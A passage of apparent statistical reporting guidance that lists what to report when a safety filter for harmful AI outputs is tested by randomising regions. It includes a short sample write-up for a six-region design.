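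- **The minimum attainable p-value:** the value itself, the test statistic and whether the test was one-sided or two-sided.
- **The outcome:** the definition of a harmful output, the grader's version and error rates, the sampling method and the smallest worthwhile effect.
- **Interim checks:** *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* asks for their dates, what triggered them, whether researchers had planned them, the statistical methods, and when they set any stopping rules.
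- **Departures from the plan:** regions that started early or late, changes to the filter or grader, and missing data.
- **The result and the decision:** the estimate, its interval, the minimum detectable effect, what the preset rule required and what the developer did.

For the example with six regions, the central part could be this short: "We chose three of six regions by lot, with all 20 possible assignments equally likely. The two-sided p-value was 0.10, the smallest possible with this design. The filter removed between 11% and 50% of harmful outputs (90% interval). We had decided to keep the filter unless this interval excluded a 20% reduction. It did not, so we kept the filter."
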